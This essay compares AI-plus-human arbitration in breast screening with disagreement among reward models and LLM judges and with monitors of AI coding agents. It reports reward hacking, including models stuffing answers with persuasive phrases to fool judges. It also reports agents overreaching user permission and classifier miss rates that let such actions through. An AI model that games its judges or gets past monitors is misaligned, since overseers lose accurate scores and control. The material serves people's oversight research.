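Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of arbitration so far, reported in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took the records of women screened at two London centres, 45,602 after exclusions, and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI program. Working in pairs, 22 experienced readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, some with two human readings and some with one human and one AI reading. Their decisions did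 not affect anyone's care, and the researchers already knew who had developed cancer within 39 months.

One centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the share of women needing arbitration there rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. The other centre arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall, and its share rose from 11.3% to 13.8%.

The program still saved work because it halved the number of human readings. Warren and colleagues estimated that it saved 36% and 44% of reading time at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a saving of about a third at both centres. The program could not process 8.7% of the original examinations, which would still need two human readers.

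The next table shows what arbitration did to the flags. "Flagged" means that at least one of the two readers wanted a recall.

| Outcome for the woman | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancer found before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
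| Cancer found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| No cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, adding the program more than doubled the share of later cancers that a reader had flagged, but arbitration removed most of that gain. With two human readers, 7.6 women per 1,000 had a cancer that led to a recall, compared with 7.8 when the program was the second reader, a difference that was not statistically significant. A companion paper, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), had simulated replacing the second human reader with the program in a larger set of women and predicted 17.7% more detected cancers.

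Calculating the share of flagged women whom arbitration left on the recall list helps explain this. When the program was the second reader, the share was 93% for cancers found at that screening, but only 27% for cancers found before the next screening and 24% for those found at the next one. For women without cancer it was also 27%. The arbiters were very good at telling visible cancers from false alarms, but no better than chance with the later cancers.

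The same was true when both readers were human. Arbitration upheld 38% and 43% of the flags on later cancers and 40% of the flags on healthy women. Distrust of AI cannot explain that result, so the arbiters' main difficulty was probably too little information in the images.

Arbiters overruled the program in 93 women who had cancer. Screening found 13 of these cancers at the time and 52 at the next round, and the other 28 appeared in between. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the program had marked only the wrong place, so those flags were right partly by luck. The arbiters also had earlier mammograms, which the program did not use, and a breast that looks unchanged since the last visit is reassuring.

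Overruling the program was reasonable on the whole. The arbiters dismissed 2,307 false flags along with those 93. Accepting all 2,400 would have meant recalling about 26 women for each one with cancer, and further tests might not have found every cancer.

Capio Sankt Göran has used one radiologist and the program in routine screening since June 2023, according to Karolinska Institutet (2023). AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports that flags rose from 7.4% to 8.7% of examinations and recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. It also reports that detected cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000 women, but the counts in the same table (93 of 16,217 and 154 of 26,629) give rates of 5.7 and 5.8. The fall in recalls is therefore better supported than the rise in detection.

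### What an arbiter has to be able to do

Among disputed cases, let s be the share of women with cancer whom the arbiter recalls, and f the share of healthy women whom the arbiter recalls. If s equals f, the arbiter's decision contains no information about who has cancer. The second opinion becomes more useful as s increases relative to f.

In a Danish study of ordinary double reading by radiologists, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), s was 91.2% and f was 47.5%. An arbiter's recall thus multiplied the odds of cancer by about

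0.912 / 0.475 ≈ 1.9,

while a dismissal multiplied them by

0.088 / 0.525 ≈ 0.17.

The arbiters were more useful for clearing healthy women than for confirming cancers.

An arbiter who always sides with the same channel adds no value. If the Stockholm readers had dismissed every AI-only flag, they would have held 1,886 discussions for nothing and missed 19 cancers. Readers can also trust AI too much. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports behaviour consistent with automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine.

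The consensus readers in Stockholm and the arbiters in London could tell which flags came from AI. Hiding the source might reduce prejudice, but it would also withhold useful evidence. In Stockholm, 1.0% of AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of flags from a single radiologist. Giving arbiters such figures seems better than hiding the source. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers how past cases turned out, showing how confident the program is in each marked area, and reducing unnecessary marks.

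A stricter threshold can also make the flags more credible. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study, a "safety net" prompted radiologists to look again at a small number of examinations that the program rated as suspicious. They saw 2,233 prompts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 9 per 100 prompts. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to consensus that the program had rated as normal, and these led to 20 diagnoses, or 0.25 per 100. However, a strict threshold leaves fainter signs unflagged, and those may include early cancers that a second channel could help detect.

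### Cancers that every reader missed

These studies provide the most information about women who were recalled. In Stockholm, women who had no flag, or whose flag the consensus readers dismissed, did not have a biopsy, so any cancer they had would be found only through symptoms or at a later screening. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between two screenings an interval cancer.

Agreement among the readers can hide many such cases. In the 2023 analysis, the program and at least one radiologist both flagged 227 of the 269 cancers, while radiologists alone flagged 23 and the program alone 19. If the program's misses were independent of the radiologists', only about

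23 × 19 / 227 ≈ 2

more cancers would have escaped all three.

Interval cancers are far more common than that. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. With standard reading, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). In a group the size of ScreenTrustCAD's, that would be about 98. Some of these tumours would have grown after the screening, and consensus readers would have dismissed others, but the gap suggests that people and programs often miss the same cancers.

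There is other evidence that AI and radiologists have difficulty with the same images. Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study of combined AI and human reading, said in AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations where the program was more uncertain.

With AI support, the interval cancer rate in MASAI was 1.55 per 1,000. This was 0.88 times the rate without AI support (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI support might have reduced interval cancers or made no difference. MASAI also does not test arbitration between AI and a radiologist as equal readers, because the AI program was used to choose how many radiologists read each mammogram and to mark suspicious areas for them.

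A larger British trial may supply the missing evidence. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that the trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader. British women are normally screened every three years, so a full count of the cancers both channels missed will take at least that long.

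## Disagreement among reward models and language-model judges

Unlike radiologists, developers of language models often have no later test to show which judgement was right, because only people can judge which of two summaries is more helpful. People are too slow to rate millions of answers, so developers use other models to rate them, when training a model and when comparing finished ones. They often use several of these raters and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error.

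### How training exploits a reward model

A reward model gives each answer a score. To build one, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to predict which answer they prefer. If two answers have the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is usually

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)),

so a lead of one point corresponds to 73%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers then adjust a language model so that its answers score higher. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

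Both methods search for high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Suppose one answer in a thousand is poor but gets the top score because of a flaw in the reward model. Someone who asks for a single answer will rarely get one of these, but best-of-1,000 sampling selects one on about 63% of prompts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation. Developers who measure only the score won't notice the decline.

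### Cautious scores from several reward models

If several reward models have different flaws, an answer that exploits one of them should score lower with the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of such a group, or ensemble. One takes the mean and another takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

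mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies all three to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| B: poor, exploits a flaw in three models | 10, 9, 8, 5, 3 | 7 | 3 | 3.6 |
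| C: poor, exploits a flaw in all five | 9, 9, 9, 8, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.8 |

The mean ranks B above A, and both cautious rules correct this. No rule helps with C, because the five models agree on it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula,

−β log(mean of e^(−r/β)).

A large β gives the plain mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. The variance penalty approximates this formula with λ = 1/(2β), but it can lower the combined score when one reward model's score rises, even if the others stay the same. With λ at 0.5, this happens when the rising score is already more than a point above the mean. The full formula avoids this problem and gives answer B 4.5 instead of 3.6.

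### What the 2023 experiments found

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judgments, as their measure of true quality. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, varying only the random seed. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the preferences were noisy. Ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% without noise and 75% with it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality.

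These results may be too favourable, because the measure of quality was itself a reward model. Any flaw the small models learned from it would have counted as quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, making 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different base models each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

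Ensembles built from different base models worked best. In one summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred the summaries these ensembles selected to the original model's in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a base model and 85.3% for single reward models. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top, so using different models mattered more than combining their scores cautiously.

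Some errors persisted with every ensemble. About 8% of the assistant answers in the human preference data were in list form, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the model's answers took that form. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training pushes answers far from the reward models' training examples, where all the reward models err in the same direction.

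### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit into mathematics. In a simple version, each reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error c that all the models share and an error u of its own. With J models and independent errors,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

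The shared error appears only in the first line. If both variances are 1, going from 5 models to 25 reduces the variance of the mean score's error from 1.2 to 1.04, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1. Disagreement rises from 0.8 to 0.96, even though the mean score becomes more accurate.

Five scores of 9 could come from an excellent answer, or from a mediocre one that all five models overrate by the same amount. Telling these cases apart requires outside information or further assumptions, because the scores are identical in both. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, training leads to a language model fitted to that bias.

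### Training against several judges since 2025

Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Many developers now also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, giving it written instructions instead of special training.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school mathematics using a language-model judge. Neither model was given the correct answers. The reward was based on the probability the judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as when the model was trained with the answer key. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this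 is the correct answer".

They then used four judges from different model families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again, because the model found phrasings that most of the judges accepted. This happened even though they averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, a fairly cautious rule that gives a single low probability heavy weight. If three judges give 99% and one gives 1%, the ordinary mean is about 75%, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to only 31%.

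Showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse. This is promising because most developers can check one answer in a hundred, but the result comes from a small model and a subject with definite answers.

Another approach keeps some judges out of training and uses them only to check progress. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with one judge that marks answers against a rubric (a list of criteria), while three strong judges from different families check the results. A stronger training judge reduced reward hacking but did not end it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such research, reports that on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% as training with a weak judge went on. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but judges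 that worked without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had left out things that matter, and adding more judges that applied it would not have produced disagreement about them.

Developers can also search for shared flaws. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a model to produce answers that fool a reward model, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. This method doesn't depend on another model happening to disagree, but it can fix only the flaws the search finds.

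### "Trust or Escalate" step by step

Developers comparing finished models can leave difficult cases undecided. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) describes a system that judges which of two answers people would prefer and passes a case on when it is unsure.

The process starts with a cheap judge. The system asks it the same question several times, usually five. Each time, it shows the judge a different set of example decisions, ideally from a different human annotator. Jung and colleagues call these runs simulated annotators. Every run gives a probability for each answer. The system averages each answer's probabilities across the runs, picks the answer with the higher average and uses that average as its confidence. If the five runs give the first answer 90%, 80%, 90%, 30% and 60%, the system picks it with 70% confidence.

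The confidence must then pass a threshold, which the system sets using cases that people have already labelled (500 in the main tests). The system starts with a very high threshold and lowers it gradually. At each step, it counts the passing cases in which the judge disagreed with people and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. It stops before that limit exceeds the chosen risk α. Suppose α is 10% and 300 labelled cases pass. With 20 disagreements, the observed rate is 6.7% and the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 24, the observed rate is 8%, still below α, but the upper limit is about 10.4%, so the threshold fails.

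If the cheap judge's confidence in a case falls below its threshold, the system escalates the case to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and then to a third if needed. The main tests used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in that order. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system abstains, and a person can decide.

The guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people, given that it decides) ≥ 1 − α,

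and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the labelled sample is misleading. Jung and colleagues set δ to 10%, so about nine in ten labelled samples should give a threshold that meets the target.

### What the guarantee delivers

The table gives average results for conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Costs are relative to the cost of asking GPT-4 once per case.

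| System | Target | Agreement with people | Cases decided | Runs that met the target | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every case | 80% | 77.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 1.00 |
| Three judges without GPT-4 | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 90.8% | 0.13 |
| Three judges, one simulated annotator | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 0.22 |
| Three judges, one simulated annotator | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 90.3% | 0.66 |
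| Three judges, five simulated annotators | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 2.85 |

When the target for summaries was 90%, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs. A version that used GPT-4 alone, and the observed rate of disagreement instead of the upper limit, met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

The calibrated threshold seems to contribute more than the simulated annotators. At the 85% target, using five simulated annotators instead of one increased the share of decided cases by only 2.3 percentage points and cost more than four times as much. Jung and colleagues also found that, in one dataset, GPT-4's confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Giving it examples with random labels reduced the gap to 11 points, and using real annotators' decisions reduced it to 9.5. Most of the improvement therefore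 came from averaging several runs rather than from imitating real people.

This design also doesn't require the simulated annotators to be independent. They are one model prompted five times, so they share its systematic errors. But the threshold depends on how often people disagreed with the judge at each level of confidence, so it accounts for the shared errors in the labelled cases.

The guarantee requires the labelled and new cases to be independent samples from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation, in which the labelled and new answers came from different chatbots, and agreement still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Training against the judge would be a much more severe change, because it selects for answers the judge overrates. The guarantee is also an average over all decided cases, so agreement could be much lower on a rare topic.

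It also does not cover the undecided cases, which are harder. With five simulated annotators, GPT-4 agreed with people on 78.5% of all cases. If GPT-4 matched the full system's agreement rate on the 63.2% of cases that the system decided, it would have agreed with people on only about 66% of the rest.

### How often models make the same mistake

Judges from different companies would be a useful check on each other if their errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 on another. For each pair of models, the study measured how often their answers matched on questions both got wrong.

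When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the larger one, it was 42% compared with 13%. Matches were more common between models from the same company or with the same basic design, and between accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement is probably due to the questions, since test writers include wrong options that tempt people too, which makes random choice too low a baseline. Whatever the cause, a system that relies on disagreement as a warning will miss the errors its models share.

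Shared mistakes also inflate grades. Suppose a judge is wrong about 20% of questions, and a weaker model is wrong about those and another 20%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge marks an extra 12% of the model's answers as correct, and the model's accuracy appears to be 72% instead of 60%. In real data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

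Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, showed that the problem extends beyond a company's own models. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent but just as accurate:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models each get 90% of four-option questions right, they should agree on about 81% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

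Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen2.5 model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Across all models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy (with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). Goel and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove similarity causes the favouritism. To prove it, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

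They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

### Nine judges, two votes

Recent research converts these correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

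independent ones. However many judges a developer adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. It measures how much information the votes carry, and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts.

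| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three newest judges were each right in about 92% of cases, and their majority vote was right in 93.3%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right in about 98%. In Kohli's tests, choosing judges from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.44 within a family to 0.39 between families. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *SynthAVE* reports a larger gap, 0.53 against 0.34, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

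Adding weaker judges makes a group more varied but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five open-weight ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right less often than the majority vote of the three newest judges on general questions (91.5% against 93.3%), but more often on safety questions (71.3% against 68.0%).

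Disagreement was still a useful warning in Kohli's data. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. When at least one judge differed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Sending every disputed item to a reliable reviewer would have caught about 250 of the 280 errors, but the reviewer would have had to check two-thirds of all items. This would also have missed the 29 errors on which the judges were unanimous, whereas independent judges would have made practically no unanimous errors.

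Item difficulty, which causes the joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model, explains only part of the shared errors. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, and it accounted for about 7% to 14% of the shortfall from independent voting on the main dataset. Models seem to share difficulties that people do not have. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

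### Questions of fact and questions of judgement

If two judges disagree about whether 391 is a prime number, one of them is wrong (it is 17 × 23). Everything so far about detecting errors applies to questions like this, which have one correct answer. But two judges can both be competent and still disagree about which of two letters of condolence is kinder, and their disagreement may only reflect differences in people's preferences.

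Many of the methods above treat a model's uncertainty and disagreement among people alike. Coste and colleagues imitated human disagreement by reversing a quarter of the preferences at random, as if the people in the minority had made mistakes. Their experiment therefore could not reveal a drawback of variance penalties that appears when people have different tastes. Suppose four judges give a frank answer 9, 9, 3 and 3, and a bland one 5, 5, 5 and 5. The frank answer has the higher mean, but the lowest-score rule and a large enough variance penalty both choose the bland one. A model trained this way may learn to avoid anything that somebody might dislike. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses one weight for the model's uncertainty and another for disagreement among (simulated) annotators. Developers could then set the second weight close to zero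 for matters of taste.

Disagreement among AI judges is a poor guide to whether a question is a matter of opinion. Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each case in a sample. On average, 90% of the labels matched the majority where the system had decided, and 82% where it had abstained. People therefore disagreed somewhat more on the abstained cases, but most still agreed. In Kohli's tests, the judges' disagreement was only weakly related to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.30. The models also shared many errors on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, so those errors can't all be matters of opinion.

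A better test is to ask several people to decide a sample of disputed cases independently, then show them the same evidence and ask again. If they converge, the question was probably factual, but if they remain divided, it probably calls for judgement.

For questions of fact, a pipeline should look for a check that does not depend on another model's opinion, such as running the code, repeating the calculation or finding the original source. If no such check exists, it should escalate the case and, during training, withhold the reward until somebody settles it. It should also check a random sample of unanimous decisions, because errors that all the judges share cause no disagreement. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their tests, to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

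For questions of judgement, escalating to a stronger model helps little, because greater ability does not determine whose taste should count. The pipeline should collect more human opinions and record how they divide, instead of keeping only the majority's choice. If people split 60 to 40, the best any judge can do is predict the majority's choice, which will match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. Developers then have to decide openly whose preferences the model should follow, or let users choose, for example between a brief style and a detailed one.

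Many answers mix matters of fact with matters of preference. Advice about a medicine, for example, contains a dose, which is right or wrong, and a tone, which some patients will like more than others. A single score doesn't show which part the judges disagree about. Scoring the parts separately lets the pipeline check the dose against a reference and leave the tone to people's preferences.

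## Several monitors checking an AI agent's actions

An AI agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them. An agent that writes software can also run commands, delete files and send data to other computers, and one that handles invoices can pay them. Companies therefore use monitors, often more than one, to check what their agents do.

### Before the action or afterwards

A blocking monitor checks each action before allowing it to run. This can prevent harm, but the monitor has to be fast because an agent may take hundreds of actions in one session.

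An asynchronous monitor reads the record afterwards, often a whole session at once. It has more time for analysis and may detect a pattern in a series of actions that each look harmless, but by then any harm has happened. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI used a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each internal coding agent session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning, and send suspicious cases to people.

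When a blocking monitor flags an action, the system can block only that action and let the agent try another way, escalate the case to a stronger monitor or a person while the action waits, or halt the whole session. Waiting is usually safer for a coding agent than for a car in a live lane, although an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable.

These checks work only if the monitor's answer controls what happens next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate, where a rejection stops the action, from an advisory review, where the system records the rejection but the agent can still go ahead.

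### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see so many prompts stop reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier (a language model that answers "allow" or "block") decides in the user's place.

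Many actions never reach the classifier. Reading and searching files need no check because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder need none because the user can review and reverse them. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

The monitor works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reads the same input, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so they judge only what the agent does.

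Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the overreaching actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has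 not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

An outside stress test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 excessive actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks and included actions that auto mode never sends to the classifier. Of the excessive actions that it does send, the classifier still missed 70.3%. Both results can be true, because a monitor's error rate depends heavily on how difficult its cases are.

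### Disagreement in one direction only

In a cascade, the second monitor sees only the actions that the first has flagged. Two monitors that both read everything can disagree in either direction, but a cascade reveals only the cases where the first flags an action and the second allows it. If the first allows an action that the second would have blocked, the disagreement goes undetected.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that Anthropic's error rates for overreaching actions apply. A million actions then divide as follows.

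| First stage | Second stage | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows | Not consulted | 914,085 | 66 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Flags | Allows | 80,919 | 104 | 1 in 780 |
| Flags | Blocks | 3,996 | 830 | 1 in 6 |

The stages disagree about 81,000 actions. Their two answers nearly cancel out, so these actions are only slightly more likely than average to be harmful. Letting them run is reasonable unless the possible harm is very large, but they include 104 of the 170 harmful actions that get through.

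The other 66 cause no disagreement. To find them, someone would have to check a random sample of the actions the first stage allowed, reading about 14,000 to expect to find one. Running the second stage on every action might not help much either. Both stages use the same model and input and differ only in the final instruction, so they probably share many mistakes.

The main reason to accept this blind spot is that a cascade saves computing. If careful reasoning takes 20 times as much computing as a one-word answer, using it on only 8.5% of actions cuts the average per action from 20 units to 2.7. A cascade also allows the first monitor to flag more actions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar design for screening chatbot conversations, where the first classifier can flag more conversations without causing too many refusals because a flag leads to a second check. Together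 with newer models and other improvements, the design cut the computing needed for screening by a factor of 5.4.

### After a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and hands control to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the session ends instead.

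False alarms therefore do little harm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to collect 20 mistaken refusals. If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million. But an agent often follows a refused action with a similar one, and the classifier may refuse it for the same mistaken reason. Three refusals in a row suggest either that the agent keeps trying something the user would not want or that the classifier keeps misreading the task, and a person can help in either case.

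Retries also give harmful actions more chances to get through. If an agent made three harmful attempts, each with an independent 17% chance, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because attempts at the same goal resemble each other and an agent that follows its instructions will not make them. Anthropic has since told the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. Users who want such an action have to run it themselves or leave auto mode.

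### People and auto mode on the same commands

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. To support the change, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares it with human approval. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

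The published totals also show how the two channels' errors overlapped.

| | Tester rejects | Tester approves |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocks | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allows | 6 | 110 |

If auto mode and the testers both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers added little because they rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The small gain was not due to the two making the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, they would both have approved about 100 of the commands, close to the actual 110.

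The result does not measure how well people review code in general, since the testers were not working on their own projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often either channel rejected a harmless one. The study did not test people who see only the cases that auto mode has refused three times. They would get far fewer prompts and would know that something unusual had happened. Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people are more attentive when a question seems worth answering. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command.

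Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained what a model identified as serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a refusal, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, so false alarms could account for most of the sessions with refusals.

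### What OpenAI does after a flag

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents. It lists four automated layers: probes for warning signs in a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and an automated investigation. People then try to intervene before an incident gets worse.

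When customers use OpenAI's Astra model, the response to a flagged action depends on whether a person is present. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex ask the user to review the action before continuing. When other software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI treats such safeguards as a second layer of defence, behind the model's own alignment.

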